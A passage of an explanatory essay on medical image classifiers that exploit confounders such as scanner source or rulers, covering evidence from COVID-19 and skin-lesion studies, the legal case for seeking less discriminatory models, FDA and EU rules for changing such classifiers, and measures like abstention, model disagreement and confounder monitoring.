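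The confounding was more extreme in early models for detecting COVID-19. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and the rest from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on such data and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Simpler networks had the same problem.

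To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers swapped the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. A marker in the style common among the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the change was significantly greater than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

Some of the remaining performance may also have come from features other than signs of COVID-19. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still pass a test on data from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

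A drop in performance on images from a new source doesn't prove that a confounder caused it. *NeuroPlast* reports that a skin-lesion model trained on images from Vienna fell from 81.7% accuracy to 65.2% on images from Barcelona, and that its melanoma detection rate fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. A confounder could have caused this, but so could a different camera or mix of patients. In *Mask of Truth*, even models that saw only the medically relevant part of the image often did little better than chance on outside data.

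Removing the known confounders may leave others that a classifier can use. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* avoided low-resolution source images and large age differences between the patient groups, and cropped the X-rays to the lungs. The networks could still use differences between the data sources to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia. An edited model may likewise have undiscovered flaws, so a practitioner comparing it with the flawed original should test both where the classifier will be used.

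All of these studies used stored images. They show how the models' answers changed, but not what happened to patients.

### The duty to look for a less harmful model

Black and colleagues argue that model multiplicity makes it harder for an organisation to defend a harmful model by saying that nothing else was accurate enough, since another model may be just as accurate and do less harm. Their main example is lending in the United States. Under the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The lender has to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. An equally accurate model with a smaller disparity between groups would be such a means.

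The argument against keeping the flawed classifier is strongest when the models are equally accurate. In the break-even example with q = 5%, the edited model is 2.3 percentage points less accurate overall, so an organisation could still object that switching would reduce accuracy. But it would have to explain why that loss matters more than the errors in the affected group.

Researchers disagree about how much a search would gain. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studied the largest possible Rashomon set, which contains every way of assigning one of two classes to N cases that stays within the accuracy tolerance. It found that the fairest models in this set were much fairer than models drawn from it at random, so developers who consider only accuracy are unlikely to end up with one of the fairest by luck. The set also grows very quickly with the tolerance,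 although in large datasets the average model in it loses as much accuracy as the tolerance allows.

These results probably overstate how much choice a developer has. The set includes arbitrary lists of answers that perhaps no trainable network could produce, and a list that is fair for the N cases at hand may not be fair for new ones. Dai and colleagues describe a more sceptical paper by Laufer and others, which shows that finding the fairest model is computationally hard in general and that a fairer model found by searching may not stay fairer on new data. Dai and colleagues reply that the search can be efficient under certain conditions. A developer has even less choice with a ProtoPNet whose backbone is fixed.

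The legal position is also unsettled. The US doctrine covers credit, housing and employment, so for medical images the argument describes good practice more than an established legal duty. An executive order has directed federal agencies to give this kind of discrimination claim lower priority, but Dai and colleagues maintain that the written law has not changed and that companies can still be liable.

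Black and colleagues propose that developers write down in advance what makes a model acceptable, justify each criterion, and consider only models that meet them all. They call these criteria a meta-rule. It should specify the result people want rather than a procedure they hope will produce it. For example, a meta-rule could require a skin-lesion classifier to detect melanoma equally well with and without a ruler in the picture, which someone can test. Removing every prototype that shows a ruler is a procedure that might not achieve this, because the model could still detect rulers through other prototypes.

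Developers should also record how much time, money and data they had for the search. If they report finding no alternative, outsiders can then judge whether they searched seriously or did only a single training run.

### Changing a medical classifier under current rules

In the United States, manufacturers of medical software must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new authorisation when a change affects the software's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Removing a confounder changes some diagnoses, so it may well require a new authorisation.

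Manufacturers can avoid a separate application for later changes by submitting a plan together with the device, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes, provided that it follows the plan exactly. The August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts of the plan. The guidance isn't binding, but US law allows such plans.

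One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that analyses skin lesions. The manufacturer's plan covers additional smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum standard, so it can add two phones after testing them. Using a heat-sensing camera or offering the software directly to patients would require a new application, because neither is in the plan. In another example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but needs a new application because it has to test the software against a different reference standard from the one it had specified.

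The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan to "remove any confounder that we discover" is probably too vague. A plan to refit the last layer on balanced images from named hospitals, with a minimum detection rate for melanoma, seems closer to the guidance's examples.

A skewed test set can make a good repair look unacceptable. A plan that allowed a loss of only two points on such a test set would have ruled out the last-layer refit that repaired the Waterbirds classifier. The FDA says test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data, which makes wrongly rejecting a repair less likely.

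The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes between planned and unplanned changes. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 43 requires that a high-risk system undergo a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", to check that it meets the legal requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

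An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other products that EU safety law already covers, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, manufacturers have to follow the existing medical-device rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* reported in May that lawmakers had agreed on a way to limit the Act's requirements where those rules already impose similar ones, but the details were not yet public.

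Another amendment could help developers find out whom a flaw affects. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, developers may now process personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

The need for approval can justify keeping a flawed model for a while, but the flaw is just as harmful in the meantime. If the model is above the break-even point, the manufacturer still has to restrict or withdraw it while preparing the repair.

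### Making a flawed classifier safer to use

The simplest measure is to use the model only with hospitals, cameras and patients for which it has passed a test. This works if the confounder depends on something staff can see in advance, such as the type of scanner, but not if it fails unpredictably from one patient to the next.

A model that can abstain leaves some images to a person. Ideally, it would abstain whenever the confounder is misleading, but nobody can know that without knowing the correct label. For example, water is easy to detect in a photograph, but whether it is misleading depends on the kind of bird.

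A practical substitute is to run the flawed and the edited model together and ask an expert whenever they disagree. If the models' errors are independent within each kind of image, then with the earlier accuracies, two classes and q = 10%, the models agree on 84% of images, and 99.1% of these shared answers are correct. The expert reviews the other 16%, and about a quarter of those are images where the confounder fails, compared with a tenth of all images. Two models with the same backbone will make many of the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

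Lockfisch and colleagues tested this idea with groups of two, five and ten of their medical models. A group answered only if all its models agreed. This rule raised accuracy on the images the group answered but left more images for people to judge. It could not catch errors that all the models shared, which remained a clear problem on the chest X-rays.

Monitoring should track the confounder as well as accuracy. Suppose that q, the share of images on which the confounder fails, rises from 5% to the break-even point of 11.4%. The flawed model's accuracy falls from 93.3% to 91%, which is hard to detect in a monthly sample of 200 images because the standard error is about 1.8 points. The number of sampled images on which the confounder fails rises from about 10 to about 23, which is much easier to detect. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds 17 or more, it has about a 92% chance of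 noticing the change in a given month and a false alarm in about 2% of normal months. However, someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for every sampled image, which may take weeks or require a biopsy.

The FDA's guidance lists questions a manufacturer should answer about monitoring after a change, including how it will detect worse performance in particular groups of patients, how it will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events, and whether it can return to an earlier version. The last question also applies to repairs, because an edited model may perform worse in use than the one it replaced.

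The manufacturer also needs to tell users about the flaw. The FDA asks how manufacturers will disclose known biases, for example in the labelling. A general warning that the model "may be less accurate in some settings" gives a doctor little to act on. A more useful warning would give the measured detection rates, which might be 90% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest drain but only 55% in patients without one. A doctor could then disregard a negative result for a patient who has no drain.
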